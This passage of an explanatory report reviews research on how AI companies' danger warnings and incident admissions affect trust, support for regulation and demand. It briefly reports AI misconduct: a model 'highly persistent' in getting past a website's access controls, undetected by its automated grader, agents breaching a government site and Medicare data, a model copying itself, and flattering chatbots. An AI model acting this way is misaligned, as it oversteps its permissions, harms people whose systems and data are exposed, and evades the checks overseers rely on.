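The delay also changed what people had to forgive, because they are more likely to see wrongdoing in a company's choice to wait at least four weeks before telling the victim than in a product fault such as an agent's misbehaviour. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor" but still considered the incident completely unacceptable. In its apology, quoted in ABC News' *Australia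 to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that it "should have handled our response better".

### When people already suspect the company of selling fear

Two of the findings seem to conflict when people suspect a developer of using danger as marketing. Fennis and Stroebe's results suggest that such a developer has the most to gain from confessing, because its reputation is already poor, while Lee's suggest that it will gain nothing, because its audience is looking for persuasive intent.

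Whether admitting an incident first helps a company probably depends on what people suspect it of. The badly regarded companies in Fennis and Stroebe's experiments had angry shareholders or dissatisfied customers. Nobody suspected them of exaggerating their faults, so the confessions were surprising. Someone who thinks AI companies advertise danger will expect them to publicise an agent that breaks into a government website, and will see the admission as confirming that suspicion.

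Details that embarrass a company should do more for its credibility than details that make its model look powerful. In one of its October reports, OpenAI describes a model as "highly persistent" in getting past a website's access controls, which a suspicious reader could take as a boast. OpenAI also admits that the automated grader checking the model's work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. A wish to sell the model doesn't explain that admission well, so the admission should make OpenAI more credible than the first detail does. No experiment has compared the two kinds of detail, so this is only an inference from the findings on surprise and persuasive intent.

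The setting of an admission should matter for the same reason. When Amodei acknowledged incidents at Anthropic in his September 2026 essay, he was arguing for coordinated limits on AI development. His readers could easily see that he was trying to persuade them, so Lee's result suggests that the admission earned Anthropic little extra trust. The purpose of a plain incident report is less obvious. Explaining why the company is confessing could help, as it did for Brian, but a suspicious reader may see an appeal to moral duty as more marketing.

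All these predictions go beyond what the experiments tested. Participants usually read one short text about an invented event and gave their opinions straight away. The public has read about a series of OpenAI incidents over several months, alongside comments from critics and victims. A nineteenth admission is less surprising than a first and may look like evidence of carelessness. The experiments also compared confessing early with being exposed by someone else, whereas OpenAI often confessed late. Participants had no reason to fear that the next incident might affect them.

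Studies of real crises are a useful check, but they cannot isolate the effect of admitting an incident first, because companies choose which incidents to admit. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that admitting an incident first may not be equally effective in every culture.

A company should get less credit for honesty when the law requires it to report an incident, since the credibility explanation depends on its having had a choice. Australia, for example, plans to create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government quickly of cybersecurity incidents. The government would still learn more under such a law, because companies could no longer lawfully leave out incidents they would rather not discuss.

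## Effects on trust in AI companies and on support for regulation

Most of the evidence so far comes from other subjects, such as health beliefs, cable television and politicians' scandals. A more direct test would be to give people the same warning from an AI developer and from an independent source, and compare their reactions. A search found no experiment that did this.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closest to testing these effects. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either a short text about AI and the environment or nothing. One version of the text described how AI saves energy, and the other compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. Each version came from either a scientist or a journalist.

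Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged about 42, and the negative text raised support by 5.4 points. This result was only just significant. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction (p = 0.027), and the more common two-sided test would give about 0.054. The same text had a far larger effect on people's belief that AI is good for the environment, lowering it by 29 points on a scale of the same length.

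Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes, only the wish for an AI-enabled fridge depended significantly on who was speaking. But neither messenger sells AI, so this experiment cannot show whether people would discount a developer's warning as marketing or believe it more readily because it seems to go against the company's interest.

Anthropic's survey of Americans gives some reason to expect the source of a warning to matter. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts.

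### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could write a warning about AI and a neutral text about AI of the same length. They would attribute each text to a developer, a university scientist or no one, and show each of the six versions to a different group of participants. A seventh group would read nothing. All participants would then rate the danger from AI, their trust in the developer, and their support for regulating AI and for a particular rule that the developer has proposed.

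The neutral text is necessary because a company's name may change people's trust in it even when the company is not warning about anything. The effect of the source on the warning is therefore a difference between two differences:

source effect = (warning − neutral text, from the developer) − (warning − neutral text, from the scientist).

Suppose trust in the developer averages 40 out of 100 after people read its neutral text and 44 after they read its warning. When the same texts are attributed to the scientist, the averages are 40 and 37. The warning therefore raises trust by 4 points when it comes from the developer and lowers it by 3 when it comes from the scientist, a source effect of 7 points. A comparison with the group that read nothing would show whether the company would have kept more trust by staying silent.

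Such an experiment needs about 3,100 people in those four groups alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.20. That is four times as many as a simple comparison of two groups needs, because a difference between two differences combines the random error of four averages. The researchers should also use several warnings, because effects vary so much from one message to another.

Experimenters would have to avoid lying about who wrote the warnings. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI would help, because both the heads of AI developers and independent scientists signed it. An experimenter could truthfully present it as the view of either group. But the statement is so vague that the results might not apply to an incident report or to an essay like Amodei's.

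### Warnings that changed people's views of AI

Two 2026 studies measured opinions before and after warnings by people who do not run AI companies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", affects readers' opinions. The wording made little or no difference to most answers among the 718 people who read such texts or plainer versions of them.

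To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another 97 people extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One extract warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe.

The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had read. Readers did not seem to hold developers any more responsible for harm than before.

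The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the articles, and the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of what the articles said. If the result is real, frightening warnings from AI developers could make people doubt safety testing, which developers often propose as the remedy for the dangers they describe.

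*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then answered objections that Kestin raised, so the event resembled a refutational two-sided message.

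About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed the most on average. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share of respondents who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction rose from 73% to 85%.

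The attendees chose to come to an event about the end of the world, and their estimates were already high compared with the 5% median that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group of people who answered the questions without attending, and some attendees may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares were also studying the effect of their own event.

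Neither study included questions about trust in AI companies or about any particular law. The health chatbot experiment described earlier, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, measured trust in the chatbots but not in the companies behind them. A few of its participants brought up the law without prompting, including one who pointed out that nobody had yet decided who is liable when an AI is wrong.

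### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms

Shoker said that talk of unproven future threats suits the industry better than talk of surveillance or data centres. Others had already made similar complaints. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

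Some of these critics worry that talk of extinction might make the public care less about present harms. Others worry that, even if the public's concerns don't change, it might take up the time of legislators, who can deal with only a few subjects in a year.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that were all about threats to humanity, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing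 style the same across groups.

The table shows how seeing headlines about threats to humanity changed people's ratings compared with seeing no headlines. If such headlines divert attention, the last three rows should be negative.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
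| Present harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures in those rows is negative, a fall of 0.42 points. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for having tested 69 hypotheses. The fall did not recur in the third and largest study, where the p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall that large is unlikely. In the first study, the headlines about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

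In the third study, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Worrying about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make the public worry less about present harms.

But the experiment's rating scale let participants be very worried about everything, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited sitting days. In the second study, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance, which is closer to the critics' concern, but the main text of their article reports no result for it.

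The evidence on legislators is anecdotal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collected some of their reactions in September 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu renewed a push for an AI "kill switch", and Congressman Don Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade colleagues to take "broad action on AI regulation". Senator Bernie Sanders called a briefing on AI's dangers. He had already proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, so he at least was pursuing a future danger and a present complaint together. However, a few reactions cannot show what Congress neglected. That would require counting the bills and hearings on surveillance, discrimination or data centres before and after the warnings, and comparing the change with the change for other subjects.

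Speakers may not have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about catastrophes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. According to its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the account that won over both sides began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the incident at Hugging Face and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the whole public would react, but these gave no sign that hearing about catastrophes made people less concerned about the other problems.

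Talk of extinction may also fail to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports "little strong evidence" that prominent warnings, including the 2023 statement, increased public interest in regulating AI. If so, campaigners for stricter laws would be wasting effort by warning of extinction, even if those warnings took nothing away from other causes.

### What makes people trust an AI company

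None of these studies measured trust in a company that had just issued a warning. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied what makes people trust AI companies in general. In February 2024 they asked 600 people in Singapore to grade descriptions of imaginary AI companies. Each description contained five statements, for example that the company follows international standards, or that it does not explain how its technology works. Each statement had three versions, and each participant graded 27 combinations after practicing on 13 others.

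| What the company does | Compared with | Change in grade |
|---|---|---:|
| Explains fully how its AI works | No explanation | +1.82 |
| Explains selectively | No explanation | +0.87 |
| Foresees benefits to society and listens to customers | Neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Its own standards | +0.62 |
| Follows national standards | Its own standards | +0.47 |
| Makes AI that copes with many complex situations | AI for standard situations only | +0.14 |

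One sentence saying that the company provides full explanations raised the grade about 13 times as much as high performance did. Participants never saw an explanation, and the sentence taught them nothing about how the technology works or how dangerous it is. The promise of openness therefore persuaded them without disclosing anything, and a developer with a reputation for candour might benefit in the same way whatever its warnings contain.

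Participants also preferred companies that follow outside standards to companies that write their own. This suggests that accepting outside rules would earn a developer some trust, though calling for them in a speech might not. No description mentioned a danger, so the experiment did not test whether people would reward a company for admitting one. The participants came from Telegram groups for people who take part in studies. They were judging companies without a history, and someone who has read about OpenAI's agents for several months may be harder to persuade.

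### Why surveys cannot show what warnings cause

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, and many ask about risk, trust and regulation together. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, as were people who knew more about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, also reports the link between knowledge and support in its own poll.

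Survey findings conflict on whether trust in companies is linked to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found, in American data from 2023, that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely supported regulation less, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported it more. The surveys differ in their countries, years and questions, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

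A correlation between thinking AI is risky and wanting it regulated does not show that warnings increase support for regulation, even if they make AI seem riskier. Something else, such as distrust of big business, could lead people to both views. Imagine 100 people, half of whom distrust big business. Among these 50, 80% think AI is risky and 80% want it regulated. Among the other 50, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that within each half, the people who think AI is risky are no more likely to want regulation than the rest.

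A pollster who pools everyone will find that 40 of the 60 people who think AI is risky want regulation (67%), compared with 20 of the 40 who do not think it is risky (50%). Believing AI is risky and wanting regulation are correlated, but only because distrust of business leads to both, so a warning that convinced everyone of the danger would not gain regulation any new supporters.

Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for some of these differences, such as age, education, income, ideology and several attitudes, but they could not adjust for anything their survey didn't measure. The influence may also run the other way, if people who already want regulation pay more attention to news about the dangers. Brodeur and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they randomly chose who read the bad news. It suggests that bad news about AI can slightly increase support for regulation.

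### Opinion before and after the September warnings

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, based on a February survey of 5,119 people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October, after Amodei and Altman had spoken in September. On a simple comparison of the two polls, the warnings seem not to have changed public opinion about the pace of AI.

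The headline figures from Pew and AP-NORC are nearly identical, but Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone answered too fast, too slow or about right. Among Pew respondents who expressed a view, about 75% said AI was moving too quickly. The headline figures therefore match only because the polls were worded differently, and comparing them can't establish whether opinion changed.

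Polls that repeat the same question allow a better comparison. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Anthropic's paper on self-improvement, the Hugging Face incident and the speeches to the Security Council all came between the two polls. Together they do not seem to have changed overall opinion on this question much, although they could have moved different people in opposite directions.

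Longer trends are weak evidence that the warnings changed public opinion. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share was higher in the two years with the most famous warnings, but 2023 was also the first full year of ChatGPT, and by 2026 many people were worried about their jobs.

Trust in the companies was low throughout. In February, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues. At the end of September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac. The questions differed, so the two results don't show that trust fell. They show that a developer's warning usually reaches people who already distrust the developer.

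### Wanting regulation without trusting the companies that propose it

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI down, and 9% opposed it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a dangerous system. Respondents could only support or oppose each measure in the Verasight survey, which probably inflated the figures, since people without an opinion tend to agree with something that sounds sensible.

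The same people were much more skeptical of the companies' motives. 43% thought the regulations proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought they were equally meant for both. The remaining 33% were unsure. The wording may have led a few more people to choose the first answer, because it included an explanation about blocking competition, but that answer was chosen almost five times as often as the second.

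If 89% of respondents support independent reviews and 43% think the companies' proposals are self-serving, at least 32% must hold both views. Strong support for regulation in a poll therefore does not show that people have accepted a developer's case for it, and people who distrust a developer may still support the measures it recommends.

The companies' own proposals also differ. In July 2026, another column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) series compared three of them. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

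Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gives some idea of how the public would rank these. In one experiment, people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations with randomly varied features. Across the seven countries, regulations that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, and regulations controlled by government were about 3 points more likely to be chosen than those controlled by companies. Americans shared both preferences but did not clearly favor either national or international rules. Amodei's agency therefore seems closest to what Americans want, and Hassabis's industry-funded body furthest from it.

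All three proposals concern the small group of models that might cause a catastrophe, but the public wants the government to do more. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A law on catastrophic risks alone would satisfy only the first wish. The critics' fear of diversion is therefore more plausible when applied to legislation than to public attention, since Congress could pass the developers' bill and leave jobs for another year even if people still worry about them.

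An experiment in the Verasight survey measured how naming a proposal's author affects support for it. Half of the respondents read that Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with Sanders' name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 48% with his name and 59% without it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A similar experiment that named Anthropic instead of Sanders, and proposed independent testing instead of the stock transfer, would show whether a developer's name reduces support for a popular rule.

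### How the results compare with the predictions

None of the experiments on AI tested the prediction that a call for regulation wins slightly more support if it answers an objection. In random pairs with one reader of each version, the prediction is that the person who read the answer would be more supportive in about 55 of 100 pairs. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how much bad news about AI raises support for regulation compared with reading nothing. If its five groups were about equal in size, the negative text raised support by a d of roughly 0.1, or about 53 of 100 pairs. Answering an objection may therefore add about as much support as the bad news itself.

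The predictions about trust now look less secure. An admission should add little to a speaker's credibility if the audience sees a selfish reason for it, and 43% of Americans already see one in the companies' proposals. The third of Americans who are unsure about the companies' motives may be the easiest to influence either way.

Trust and support for regulation may also move in opposite directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports that people who distrust AI companies are more supportive of regulation. If that is right, and the distrust causes the support, a warning that damages a developer's reputation could still help to pass the law the developer asks for.

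## Effects on demand: the argument that danger sells

Many critics think that AI developers' warnings help to sell their products. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case in the Fortune article *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and jokes that a technology that can end civilisation can surely deal with your email. AI companies have raised enormous sums and need to show that they are building something extremely powerful.

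Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Other versions of the argument are mainly about attracting investment. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue agents generate press coverage and impress investors.

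Serazio thinks the warnings work as a pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. The argument has four steps:

1. A claim that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. People who hear the warning draw that conclusion.
3. Their belief in the product's power raises demand by more than fear lowers it.
4. The developer that gave the warning therefore gains.

The third step is a claim about quantities. If *q* is the share of hearers who infer that the product is powerful, *g* is how much this raises their willingness to buy, and *f* is how much fear lowers willingness to buy on average among all hearers, then

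change in demand = q × g − f.

Suppose fear lowers average willingness to buy by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a quarter of the people who hear the warning infer that the product is powerful. That inference must raise their willingness by more than 12 points on average for the warning to increase demand.

Even if a warning increases demand, the developer that gave it may not be the one that gains. The 2023 statement on extinction was about AI in general, so any impression of power it gave applied equally to the models of companies that had not signed it. A developer is more likely to gain when it warns about one of its own models.

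### Whether people infer power from danger

Only some dangers imply power. A model that can break into a hospital network must be good at finding flaws in software. But ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes implies a weakness, and a tendency to flatter users is not a power that most customers would pay more for. Even a real power may be irrelevant to the buyer, since skill at hacking is weak evidence of skill at bookkeeping.

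Warnings about jobs fit the argument unusually well. Olson notes that Altman and other executives have lately talked less about threats to civilisation and more about AI destroying jobs. To an employer, a warning that AI will replace office workers is also a promise of lower wage costs, so the employer doesn't have to infer the benefit from the danger.

A developer can make a model seem more powerful by leaving out details. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, though they resemble the compulsory list of side effects in a drug commercial. According to the article, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model without mentioning the testers' prompts and interventions. Readers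 would credit the model with more initiative than it had shown, as they would in the earlier example of a model that copied itself when instructed to.

Customers who infer from a warning that a model is powerful may also be right. Axios points out that the leading developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. A warning may therefore be the first sign outsiders get of a real advance. Customers who respond by buying would then be acting on good information, although they could not check it at the time.

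Hou and colleagues come closest to testing whether people draw the inference. The 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks also answered six questions before and after reading: whether AI would equal doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would prefer an AI in each role, and whether AI would replace human experts and human interaction. Their combined answers hardly moved, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no change.

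This counts somewhat against the second step, because people who had just read that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons did not become noticeably more likely to expect it to take over human work. But the combined measure mixes AI's ability with readers' preferences. A reader who became both more impressed by AI and more afraid of it might expect better AI doctors but be less willing to see one, and the two changes would cancel out. The results for the six separate questions were inconclusive. The researchers also did not compare these readers with the study's other groups, who answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles about AI.

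Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. In a sense, that is a belief about AI's power, but it is very different from believing that the product is useful.

### Warnings attached to AI products

Researchers know more about how much warnings reduce demand. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner identified the chatbot as AI. A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

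The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery and the version that mentioned harm both made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again (d = −0.15 and d = −0.11, respectively). If 100 people who saw a warning were randomly paired with 100 who saw no label, the person who saw the warning would be more willing to return in about 46 or 47 pairs. Both warnings also slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but users felt just as understood by it.

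The warning labels did not reliably protect users from the flattery. People who saw a label were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw none, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The study could have missed a small benefit, since the confidence interval for the strongest label's effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right ran from −0.20 to 0.02. It also recorded whether participants said they would return, but not whether they did.

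More detailed warnings had a larger effect in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, the experiment on health information described earlier. Participants who read cards explaining particular risks rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual one-line disclaimer (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot or a traditional search engine for five tasks. This comparison is closer to a choice between products than a trust rating is. The table shows how much the cards changed participants' preference for the chatbot.

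| Task | Change in preference for the chatbot (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | −0.30 to 0.09 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

Only the first two changes were significant in the study's main tests. People still preferred chatbots for companionship regardless of what they had read, perhaps because a list of web pages is a poor substitute for conversation. If so, a warning will reduce demand for a developer's product most where customers have a good alternative. However, the comparison between tasks was exploratory, and the differences could be due to chance.

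Both experiments used warnings about faults. A reader who learns that a chatbot flatters people or makes up medical facts has no reason to think it more powerful, so the results estimate *f* but not *q* or *g*. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned customers to see a warning that a model is dangerously capable and then offered them the model.

Some users do find warnings reassuring, though for a different reason than critics give. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that warned people about risks during their chats. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change to match. Trust ratings rose for five participants, four of whom said this was because the extension reassured them or had not flagged the answers they received. When a tool flags some answers, users may therefore take the absence of a flag on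 others as an endorsement.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Such comments show that the reaction exists, but not how common it is. The study was exploratory and had only 52 participants, most of them with master's degrees. Participants' ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them did not differ significantly between small, bold and banner formats. The measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most effective format.

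A study of real funding decisions found the largest losses. Since August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required people raising money for a project to explain how they use AI in it. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared the change in funding for projects that used AI with the change for other projects over the same period. The rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average backer also pledged about a fifth less.

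Projects lost less when the disclosure was detailed and sounded authentic, and more when its tone was very positive. In follow-up experiments, very positive disclosures made people suspect the creators of exaggerating their use of AI and doubt their competence. Authentic wording only made the loss smaller, and these disclosures were about the use of AI, not its dangers, so the results give a developer limited reason to think it should warn plainly and in detail. Wang and Liang also identified AI projects by keywords. Because the rule made creators mention AI, the projects found afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

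Developers' advertising gives another reason to doubt that danger attracts ordinary users. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If marketing departments believed that talk of catastrophe increased subscriptions, they would presumably put more of it in their commercials.

### Small flaws and purchases made later

Consumer research offers two ways a warning might raise demand without implying that the product is powerful. One is the blemishing effect, mentioned earlier. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found that a little negative information improved people's opinion of a product when it came after the good points and people were not thinking hard. This could help a chatbot company that mentions occasional errors after describing what its product can do, but it does not apply to a chief executive who opens with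 the loss of human control.

The other involves delay. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed Israeli consumers advertisements with or without a warning about side effects. In one experiment, 71 smokers could order packs of a new cigarette brand for delivery within a day or in three months. In another, 74 women who used artificial sweeteners could buy some immediately after seeing the advertisement or two weeks later. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages.

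| Product | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cigarettes (packs ordered) | Delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes (packs ordered) | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener (packages ordered) | Immediately | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener (packages ordered) | Two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss drug (rating) | Immediately | 3.17 | 4.29 |
| Hair-loss drug (rating) | Two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

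In all three experiments the warning reduced the product's appeal at first but increased it after a delay. Steinhart and colleagues explain this with construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. Someone about to buy thinks about the side effects, while someone considering a purchase months away, or remembering an advertisement from two weeks ago, mainly registers that the advertiser was honest enough to include a warning. In a follow-up with 100 women, general recollections such as "I saw a warning" made up about 21% of what they recalled of the sweetener advertisement soon after seeing it, and 63% after several days.

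A seller would gain overall only if enough customers bought later. With the sweetener figures, if *s* is the share of customers who buy after a delay, the warning increases total sales when

0.33 × (1 − s) + 2.92 × s > 5.50 × (1 − s) + 0.80 × s,

which means that *s* must be above about 71%. For the cigarettes it must be above about 34%. A chatbot subscription that people buy within minutes of reading about it would probably lose by the warning, while a company that takes six months to choose a supplier might respond more like the delayed groups.

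Most of these groups had fewer than twenty people, and their orders varied widely. In the group of smokers who ordered an average of 5.16 packs, the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few large orders could have produced much of the difference. Several results barely reached significance, including the one for delayed sweetener purchases, whose p-value works out at almost exactly 0.05. The effect is also surprising, since the 23 marketing professors who looked at the cigarette advertisement tended to expect the opposite. A surprising effect from small samples needs a large replication before a company or a critic relies on it.

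The explanation also fits some AI warnings much better than others, because it requires the danger to be a secondary detail that fades with distance. In a warning about extinction, the danger is the main point. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether a voluntary warning works better than a compulsory one, but most people in their pilot studies did not believe the warning was voluntary. AI developers' warnings are usually voluntary, which could make them seem more honest than the warning on a cigarette advertisement, or more like marketing.

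### Users, business customers and investors

An average effect on demand would hide large differences between audiences. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei's warnings appeal to engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, but drive away the general public.

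Gioino compares AI companies with airlines, which learned to keep danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because they might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. An aviation security expert Gioino cites says the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. Gioino thinks Anthropic's talk of safety similarly makes people regard all AI as unsafe. One Anthropic television commercial showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted, and Altman at first thought it was satire.

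The airlines' habits show what their marketing departments believed, but Gioino gives no ticket sales figures. Gioino also concedes that specialists would arguably have trusted Anthropic's motives anyway, in which case the warnings may have added little to their demand.

The poll evidence on ordinary users mostly measures opinion. Rob Walker, in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, blames executives' gloomy messages for part of AI's unpopularity and cites a March NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. According to Gioino, Amodei answers that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered benefits such as cures for diseases. Neither explanation is supported by a comparison that could distinguish its effect from the other's. Walker and Gioino both acknowledge that people are using AI more even as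 they think worse of it, so demand has not yet fallen despite AI's bad reputation.

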